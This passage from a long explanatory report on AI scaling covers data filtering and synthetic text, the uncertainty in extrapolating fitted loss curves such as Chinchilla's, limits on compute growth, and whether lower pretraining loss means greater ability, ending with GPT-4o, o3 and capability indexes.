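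The table applies the repetition formula, with R* = 15, to a training run of 33 trillion tokens, the same length as V4-Pro's, and to a run ten times as long.

| Text | Passes, 33 trillion tokens | Effective tokens | Passes, 330 trillion tokens | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 8.7 | 27 trillion | 87 | 61 trillion |
| RefinedWeb filters | 1.1 | 33 trillion | 10.6 | 252 trillion |
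| Unfiltered | 0.1 | 33 trillion | 1.4 | 329 trillion |

For the shorter training run, the strictly filtered text is better than RefinedWeb if each of its tokens is worth at least 1.2 times as much as a RefinedWeb token. For the longer run, each would have to be worth more than four times as much. Developers should therefore filter less strictly as compute grows.

Mohri and colleagues tested whether any filter would still help with enough compute. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They trained models of different sizes for many passes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, then measured the loss on three other collections of text. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions gave a lower loss than the unfiltered text however long training lasted. For models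 with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text started out worse but eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions.

Even scrambled text could help. When the researchers added documents with their words in random order, small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters got better after about 11 billion tokens of training, except when the scrambled text was eight times as large as the original sample. A scrambled sentence about France and Paris still contains both words, so a large enough model can apparently learn that they occur together without losing its knowledge of normal word order.

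The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the pool. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens to overtake RefinedWeb, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full pool would need about 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times as much as the largest known training run. That is enough compute to train a dense model with about 170 trillion parameters on four passes over the pool. The estimate is very uncertain, since the full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest one they tested, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models.

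Filtering still makes sense for today's budgets. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared several passes over a small, strictly filtered set of German text with a single pass over a larger, less filtered one. The filtered text gave better results at every model size and token budget in the study, and models were still improving after seven passes. This is consistent with the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, in which unfiltered text gave better results only after much longer training.

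Developers can also filter loosely at first and more strictly later. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 10 trillion tokens of varied text, followed by another trillion from the same collection after much stricter filtering for quality.

### Text written by models

In 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues considered this kind of synthetic text one of the most promising ways around a shortage of human-written text, but found the evidence mixed.

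The main danger comes from training each new model on the output of the last. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If the model then writes 10,000 documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fact. A model trained only on those documents could not learn it, and neither could later models trained the same way. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first, and the text becomes more uniform with each generation. Villalobos and colleagues reviewed studies in which the harm was smaller when developers mixed synthetic text with human text. The human text keeps reintroducing the rare material.

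Synthetic text works best where something other than the model can check it. A developer can run a program against tests or verify each step of a proof, and keep only the correct outputs. Checking adds information the model did not have, namely which of its answers are right. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data, but most ordinary prose can't be checked in this way.

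Developers also use synthetic text to get more out of good human text. *Kimi K2* gives this as Moonshot's reason for including synthetic text in pretraining. It could be an alternative to repeating documents word for word, though a model can introduce errors when it rewrites them. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, but note that progress in pretraining would stall if such text turned out to be of little use.

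Factual errors are probably more harmful than poor style. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough of its training documents stated it. Large models coped with random strings because these look nothing like normal text, but fluent false statements do look like normal text. In a small check of Common Crawl on four exam subjects, documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Synthetic text could be worse in this respect if a model repeats the same mistake across many documents.

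Developers who train on new crawls also take in some synthetic text unintentionally. Voronoi's *Major Online Domains Now Have More AI Content; But By How Much?* (2026) reports a Pew Research analysis of 490,000 English web pages from Common Crawl. In January 2026, a detection program classified 9.4 percent of the text on .com pages as AI-written, 4.6 percent on .org pages and 1.0 percent on .edu pages. At these levels, most of the crawl is still human text, so training on it is very different from training only on another model's output. Developers could avoid nearly all synthetic text by using crawls from before 2023, but those crawls contain nothing about later events.

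## How far a fitted scaling curve can be extended

Some of the largest numbers in this debate, such as the 10³⁰ FLOP at which unfiltered text might overtake filtered text, come from extending a curve far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. Several curves can fit those runs equally well and then diverge beyond them, so a close fit does not make the extension reliable. The Chinchilla data are the best-studied case.

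### Two fits to the same runs

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their final losses. They did not have the original numbers, so they read them off the coloured points in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs, to within about 0.01. They left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240 runs.

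| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The difference came mainly from a mistake in the original team's program, which the team confirmed. The program averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best constants. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

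Now take two training runs. One has a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, well inside the range of the experiments. The other has 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens, and needs a hundred million times as much compute (1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP). The two sets of constants give these predictions, rounded to three decimals:

| | Irreducible loss | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
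|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller run, original fit | 1.693 | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.531 |
| Smaller run, refit | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| Larger run, original fit | 1.693 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 1.744 |
| Larger run, refit | 1.817 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 1.844 |

For the smaller run, the predictions are almost identical. The irreducible losses differ by 0.124, but the original fit has a larger data term that offsets this difference. For the larger run, the other terms have nearly vanished and offset only 0.024 of it, so the predictions are 0.100 apart.

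A gap of 0.1 is large at this scale, because the original fit predicts a loss of 1.844 for a run with about 1,400 times less compute at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. According to the refit, no model of this kind could reach a loss of 1.744.

The refit matches the reconstructed data better and implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods of the 2022 study. But its estimate of the irreducible loss has a standard error of 0.03, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 1.76 and 1.88. The advice on dividing compute is more secure, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still held after various changes to the original analysis.

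### Many curves through the same points

Better software would have prevented that slip, but some ambiguity remains even when the fitting goes well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and those for Llama 3. They fitted each set by the usual method, searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest measured compute. Depending on the set, the compute needed to reach the same loss was 14 to 146 times as high on the most pessimistic curve as on the most optimistic one.

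Part of this spread came from poor fitting. The usual method starts from a grid of guesses for the constants and improves each one, but it may not find the best constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a program that divides all the possible constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any constants in each box could give. It discards every box that cannot beat the best fit so far and splits the others, until almost no room for improvement is left. The usual method's error was between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum found this way. But in a test on artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the minimum still differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted for the same loss.

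The irreducible loss is especially hard to estimate from small runs, because their losses are all far above it. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared several estimates of the scaling curve, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data and predicted well over a tenfold increase in scale, but their irreducible losses varied widely. Longer forecasts depend more on this constant, which the data determine least well. In the two Chinchilla fits, it makes up about 70 percent of the predicted loss for the smaller run and at least 97 percent for the larger one.

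Leaving out the constant term, the irreducible loss, does not solve the problem because it distorts the fitted exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of open models, with and without an irreducible loss. The exponent changed by nearly a factor of two, and the fit without the constant had almost ten times the squared error. The straight line usually drawn on logarithmic axes to show a scaling law therefore only approximates a curve that flattens.

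### When the curve changes shape

So far, the formula has been the same and only its constants have varied. The formula itself could also be wrong. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve whose exponent changes at one or more breaks. With one break, it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here x is compute, data or another measure of scale, and a is the irreducible error. The break is at d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Far below d, the large bracket is close to 1 and the error above a falls with exponent c₀. Far above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. With c₀ = 0.15 and c₁ = −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in scale reduces the error above a by 29 percent before the break and 21 percent after it. If f is 0.1, the curve at a tenth of d differs from an unbroken power law by less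 than one part in a billion.

Caballero and colleagues fitted several formulas to smaller runs and tested them on larger ones. Their own formula, a broken power law, gave the best predictions on 75 percent of 20 language tasks, while the next best formula did so on 10 percent. But only five of those tasks measured the loss of a language model. On these, an ordinary power law with an irreducible loss was accurate to within 0.2 percent, and on one it did better than the broken law. The evidence for breaks is much stronger for scores on particular tasks than for average loss.

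A scaling curve can break sharply with little warning. When a transformer was trained to add four-digit numbers, its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues could predict the later results only when they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed runs that reached 415. There is currently no way to predict a sharp break well beyond the largest run.

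More gradual departures from a fitted curve are also hard to see. In the comments on blogger Vladimir Nesov's forecast *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), one reader examined the experiments behind Farseer, a rival to the Chinchilla formula with nine constants instead of five. The Chinchilla formula explained 99.17 percent of the variation in the losses from those experiments, yet its errors were systematic at both ends of the range. A curve can therefore fit very well overall even when the trend bends away from it. This does not show that Farseer predicts better, since a formula with more constants fits data more easily.

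The choice of test text can also bend the curve, because models improve at different rates on different kinds of text, as *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* found. Suppose half of a test set improves with an exponent of 0.2 and the other half with 0.1, and both start 0.5 nats above their irreducible loss. A fit to small runs would give an exponent of about 0.15. Extrapolating that fit over a hundred-million-fold increase in compute gives an average loss 0.032 nats above the irreducible level, but the true figure is 0.046, because the slower half now contributes most of the excess loss.

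A forecast also assumes that the large run will be tuned about as well as the small ones. Developers can try many learning rates on a small model, but they usually train the largest model only once. If the small runs are better tuned, the large run's loss ends up above the curve. If the smallest runs are the worst tuned, as Porian and colleagues found with the settings of 2020, the curve can be too steep, which also makes the forecast too optimistic.

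### Forecasts that succeeded

Despite all this, developers have forecast the loss of large runs well. The GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes the best-known case. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, using none of that run's results, and measured loss on internal code that was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve. Marin's forecast, accurate to 0.2 percent over a 300-fold increase in compute, is easier to check because Marin published it in advance.

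Loss has also followed a smooth trend over a very wide range of model sizes, from Kaplan and colleagues' models of under a thousand parameters to GPT-3. In the Stanford HAI article *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained*, a researcher says that the best-known developers "bet the farm" on such extrapolations and were right. Companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts, so the published record probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Still, developers would have found it hard to keep using the method for such expensive training runs if its forecasts had often been badly wrong.

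These successes are compatible with the wide spread that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, because that spread is in compute. Loss changes so slowly with compute that a small error in the forecast loss can mean a large error in the compute needed to reach it. By the original Chinchilla fit, lowering the loss by 1 percent at 10²⁸ FLOP would take more than ten times as much compute. Successful forecasts have also covered factors of hundreds or thousands within one training recipe. They are good evidence that a curve will hold over the next run or two, but much weaker evidence that it will hold over a factor of a hundred million.

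### Why loss might follow a power law

A theory that explained the curve would be a better reason to extend it than a good fit. One explanation starts from the data. Researchers can break data down into independent patterns and rank them by how much of the variation each accounts for. In many kinds of data, the strength of the k-th pattern falls roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$. If a model with N parameters could represent just the N strongest patterns, its remaining error would be the sum of all the weaker ones:

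$$\sum_{k > N} k^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{N^{-(\alpha - 1)}}{\alpha - 1}$$

This is a power law in N. With α = 1.3, the error falls as $N^{-0.3}$, so doubling the model size cuts the error by 19 percent. More training data has a similar effect because it lets the model estimate weaker patterns reliably. IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, describes a fuller version of this theory, in which it is best to increase model size and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

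A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, an earlier post by Nesov, argues that the world contains so many rare things that even after trillions of tokens, a model has still learned some of them poorly. It learns a few more from each further batch of text, with smaller and smaller gains.

Such theories help explain why the curve is smooth, but they leave uncertainty about the data. The power law in loss continues only as long as the ranking of patterns keeps the same slope, and nobody has measured the slope for patterns too rare for current models to learn. The theories also assume that new text comes from the same source as the old. The commenter notes that developers may already have used their best text. If the next trillion tokens are worse, the run will no longer follow the curve set by the earlier ones.

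### The argument from diminishing returns

Even if the curve holds, it may be a poor reason for optimism, because further progress would require extremely large increases in compute. The philosopher Toby Ord made this case in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for compute, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

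Under a formula with an irreducible loss, each further reduction in loss of the same size takes more compute than the last. The table starts from a compute-optimal run with the same training compute as Chinchilla and uses the original constants.

| Loss | Compute for this step, compared with the step before | Total compute, compared with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 1.917 | | 1 |
| 1.867 | 5 times | 5 |
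| 1.817 | 9 times | 45 |
| 1.767 | 28 times | 1,300 |
| 1.717 | 1,400 times | 1.7 million |

By the refit, the last two steps are impossible at any price, since both are below its irreducible loss.

A small fall in loss need not mean a small change in the model, because its effect on probability multiplies over the tokens of a text. If a model's loss on a 1,000-token solution falls by 0.05 nats per token, the probability that it writes exactly that solution rises by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹. Most of that factor may reflect wording that doesn't affect whether the solution is correct, so tests of ability are needed to show whether the change is useful.

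The other reply is that progress does not have to come entirely from more arithmetic. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work, and that the resources needed to do it depend on efficiency. Better chips, software and training methods can all reduce those resources without changing the law.

By the original fit, fivefold annual growth in compute removes 22 percent of the error above the floor each year. The small runs of Patel and Han imply that better text and training recipes together multiplied efficiency by about 1.9 a year. If that also held for large models, effective compute would grow more than ninefold a year and remove roughly 29 percent of that error. This helps substantially, but Ord's argument still applies. When a method only shifts the curve, the next shift of equal size produces a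 slightly smaller gain, so keeping up the rate of progress requires continued discoveries as well as more chips.

### Chips, power and money

Whether the curve is right is a separate question from how far developers can move along it. As *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* points out, running out of compute or text would stop progress without showing that the law was false.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers have outpaced the chip supply partly by training for longer and partly by taking a larger share of the chips, and both have limits.

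Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they will reach a full year around 2029, with a 90 percent range of 2026 to 2036, and are unlikely to get longer than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the world total.

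Money would then become the main obstacle. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's output. Even with improving chips, spending would have to more than double each year to keep compute growing fourfold annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to dramatically accelerate economic growth. Cloud companies are already near the limit of what they can pay from current income. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

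Large projects also take longer. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre usually takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion would have to wait longer each time. If the trend at the time had continued, a developer would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, and these delays would push that to about 2035.

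Electricity looks less likely to stop growth before 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calculated that single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were already discussing, could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A later analysis by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, projects that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that current growth can probably continue until then. It lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

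Nesov's year-by-year forecast assumes three months of pretraining at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed and uses estimates of how many gigawatts of each chip generation a leading company will have.

| Year of model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

Compute grows about fourfold a year until 2029 and about 1.7-fold a year after that. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov had similarly expected growth to become three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029, so that repeating the advance of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

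Computing power would keep growing even if spending did not, because companies would still add chips every year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought 49 percent more AI computing power each year since 2023. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take almost six years, compared with less than a year and a half at the current fivefold annual growth.

Nesov's figures imply a 170-fold increase in training compute from 2026 to 2031. Both Chinchilla fits predict that, with enough text and the methods of 2022, this increase would remove 55 to 60 percent of the remaining error above the irreducible loss. The loss would fall by only 0.02 to 0.04 nats, which is less than a third of the difference between the two fits' estimates of the irreducible loss.

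## Whether lower prediction error means greater ability

A fall in loss of 0.02 to 0.04 nats by 2031 would matter only if it made models better at tasks people want done. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, but people usually count a task as either done or not, so loss and task success rates can change very differently.

### How smooth loss can produce a sudden score

Take a calculation with ten steps, all of which have to be right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole calculation succeeds with probability p¹⁰. The loss on a step is −ln p, so the success rate for the whole calculation is *e* to the power of minus ten times that loss. Suppose that the loss per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

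| Relative compute | Loss per step | Steps right | Whole calculations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 60.7% |

The share of correct steps rises steadily, but the share of correct calculations stays near zero and then climbs quickly. The smallest model would get about one calculation in 3,000 right. On a test of 100, it would almost certainly get none right, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability.

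Taking the logarithm of the success rate makes the curve smooth again, because the logarithm of p¹⁰ is 10 ln p. In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI used this to accurately forecast GPT-4's average logarithm of the pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of one wrong answer from 0.15 to 0.35. Its loss on the right answer would fall from 1.61 to 1.20, but it would now pick the wrong answer.

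### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. In the GPT-3 family, scores on simple arithmetic stayed near zero up to about 13 billion parameters and then rose sharply. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models' scores could not have predicted such abilities.

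Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option highest. When the researchers scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer needed correcting, the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger test set, even the small models did measurably better than chance on exact answers. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

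The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual improvement, and found that loss on several emergent tasks kept falling while the scores stayed flat. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in the score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. But users often need the whole answer to be right. A program with 90 percent of its lines correct may not run, so the point at which models start to complete whole tasks still matters. A smooth metric helps to forecast that point only if someone has already chosen the metric and measured it on smaller models.

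### Loss thresholds

Some jumps also remain under smooth metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how many tokens they were trained on. On some tasks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On MMLU, on a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and on school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

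Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two sets of exam questions with a smooth metric, the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and still found the threshold. This is good evidence that strict scoring does not explain every jump, although it does not show what changes in the model at that point.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to the vocabulary and text in that study, so other developers can't use it as a general threshold. Models with equal loss are also less likely to have equal ability when their architectures differ, as happened with the Funnel Transformer on SuperGLUE and sparse mixtures of experts on reading comprehension.

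### Forecasting task scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the experiment could also reverse a conclusion. For example, the text used to measure loss sometimes determined which of two training datasets looked better.

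Forecasts can be more accurate when researchers choose the tasks and design the small runs for forecasting. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicts a large model's loss on the correct answers from its size and number of training tokens, then converts this loss into a task score with an S-shaped curve. The researchers fitted both steps to small models and applied them to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. On four of eight tasks, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both models. On the other four, they were off by 6.9 points on average.

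Some of those errors came from noise in the tests. On the tasks with poor forecasts, the large models' scores varied a good deal between neighbouring points late in training, so even a perfect trend line would have missed some of them. Noise may also be part of the reason the 39 percent in Lourie and colleagues' study is low. In addition, researchers have no trend to extend when all the small models are guessing on a test.

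### GPT-4o and o3

These studies concern models shortly after pretraining, and later training can change ability far more than one would expect from the differences in loss between recent models. To compare models, the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit the results, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

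Anthropic has its own version of this index, called AECI. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 scaling study, used it to compare models whose pretraining losses the two companies had just published. The table combines those losses, from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), with Epoch AI's published scores for the same models. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

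| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable because each company measured loss on its own text. Within each company, ability rose greatly while loss hardly changed. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's, nearly the whole distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The indexes probably use different tests. Benjamin Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's has more coding and long tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores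 in Epoch AI's. Both indexes show a large gap between o3 and GPT-4o, so it is unlikely to come from one company's choice of tests.

The usual explanation is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI used it on a large scale to produce o1 and o3, reasoning models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the analysts' newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. That would explain why their losses are almost identical, because the loss describes the base model and so excludes anything later training adds.

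According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI instead scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 9 or 10 points higher, so better prediction went with greater ability. But o3 scored even higher, even though its loss was the same as the older base model's.

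It is harder to say how much of o3's gain came from the reinforcement learning itself, because reasoning models also use much more compute for each answer and the companies introduced both changes at about the same time. Other improvements after pretraining seem to matter too, since the table shows that Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 3 to 4 points before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

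### Why reinforcement learning still depends on the base model

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only after the model has produced one. Suppose a developer lets each model from the ten-step example attempt one calculation 64 times. The smallest model has a 2 percent chance of getting it right at least once. The next model, with ten times the compute, has a 69 percent chance, and the one after that is almost certain to succeed. The first two would both score close to zero on an ordinary test, but a developer could train the second far more easily.

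If reinforcement learning then raised that model's success on each step from 67 to 90 percent, its success on the whole calculation would rise from 1.8 to 35 percent, with no change in pretraining loss. A small improvement in a base model can therefore have a large effect after later training, and the same base model can end up with very different abilities depending on how a developer trains it further.

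Developers can avoid part of this problem by giving credit for correct steps or by starting with easier tasks, but a stronger base model still gives them more successes to reward. This supports Pachocki's view that later techniques mostly harness what pretraining has produced, although loss does not measure how well a developer has harnessed it.

### The acceleration of 2024

If reinforcement learning caused much of the gain in ability, progress should have sped up when companies began to use it heavily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this with four measures of ability:

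- ECI
- the time horizon that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates from the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the scores of earlier models, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months, then added another model to the data and repeated the test. This method favours curves that forecast well over curves that only fit past results closely.

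Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On ECI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact shape of the acceleration is uncertain.

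The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had done little training for these conditions. The other three measures are mostly mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The speed-up may therefore have been much smaller in work that is hard to check. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a change in its trend is hard to detect.

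The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 for ECI, five months before the first reasoning models, and in October 2024 for METR's time horizon. *General capability* raises the more basic objection that, as with IQ, the size of a point on ECI depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. Developers also work to raise their scores on popular benchmarks, so both ECI and the time horizon could have accelerated because of a shared flaw in measurement.

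### One speed-up at each company

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the acceleration in ECI that year came from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled around the introduction of reasoning models, and because its models then led the field, the overall trend sped up too. Anthropic's pace did not increase at that time, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

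Epoch AI's published scores broadly fit this account. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 18 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The second Anthropic rate is only approximate because it covers less than nine months.

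If each company had one speed-up, the overall trend did not double twice. Many people attribute Anthropic's recent progress to coding agents that help with AI research, but nobody proposed that cause for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when agents were much weaker. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

The timing leaves some doubt about nostalgebraist's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, well before the change in Anthropic's trend, and scored 7.5 points higher than the version released four months earlier. The explanation works only if Anthropic greatly increased its use of reinforcement learning some time after first applying it to reasoning. Two similar changes in slope could also have different causes. Better pretraining is another possible explanation, since Anthropic's loss was falling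 faster by 2026. ECI scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What loss can forecast

Loss is most useful for forecasting the strength of a base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recommends it as a research tool for this purpose but argues against relying on it alone to set limits on AI development. He describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). That fits GPT-4o and o3, provided the developer trains the base model competently after pretraining. The bound is also only a tendency, since it can differ between architectures.

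Over longer periods, prediction error and measured ability can change at very different rates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI's index (ECI) rose by 27 points between the two. OpenAI switched to a different vocabulary with GPT-4o, which may hide some improvement in prediction, but that could hardly explain such a large gain in ability. Since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster than before, but 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in ECI.

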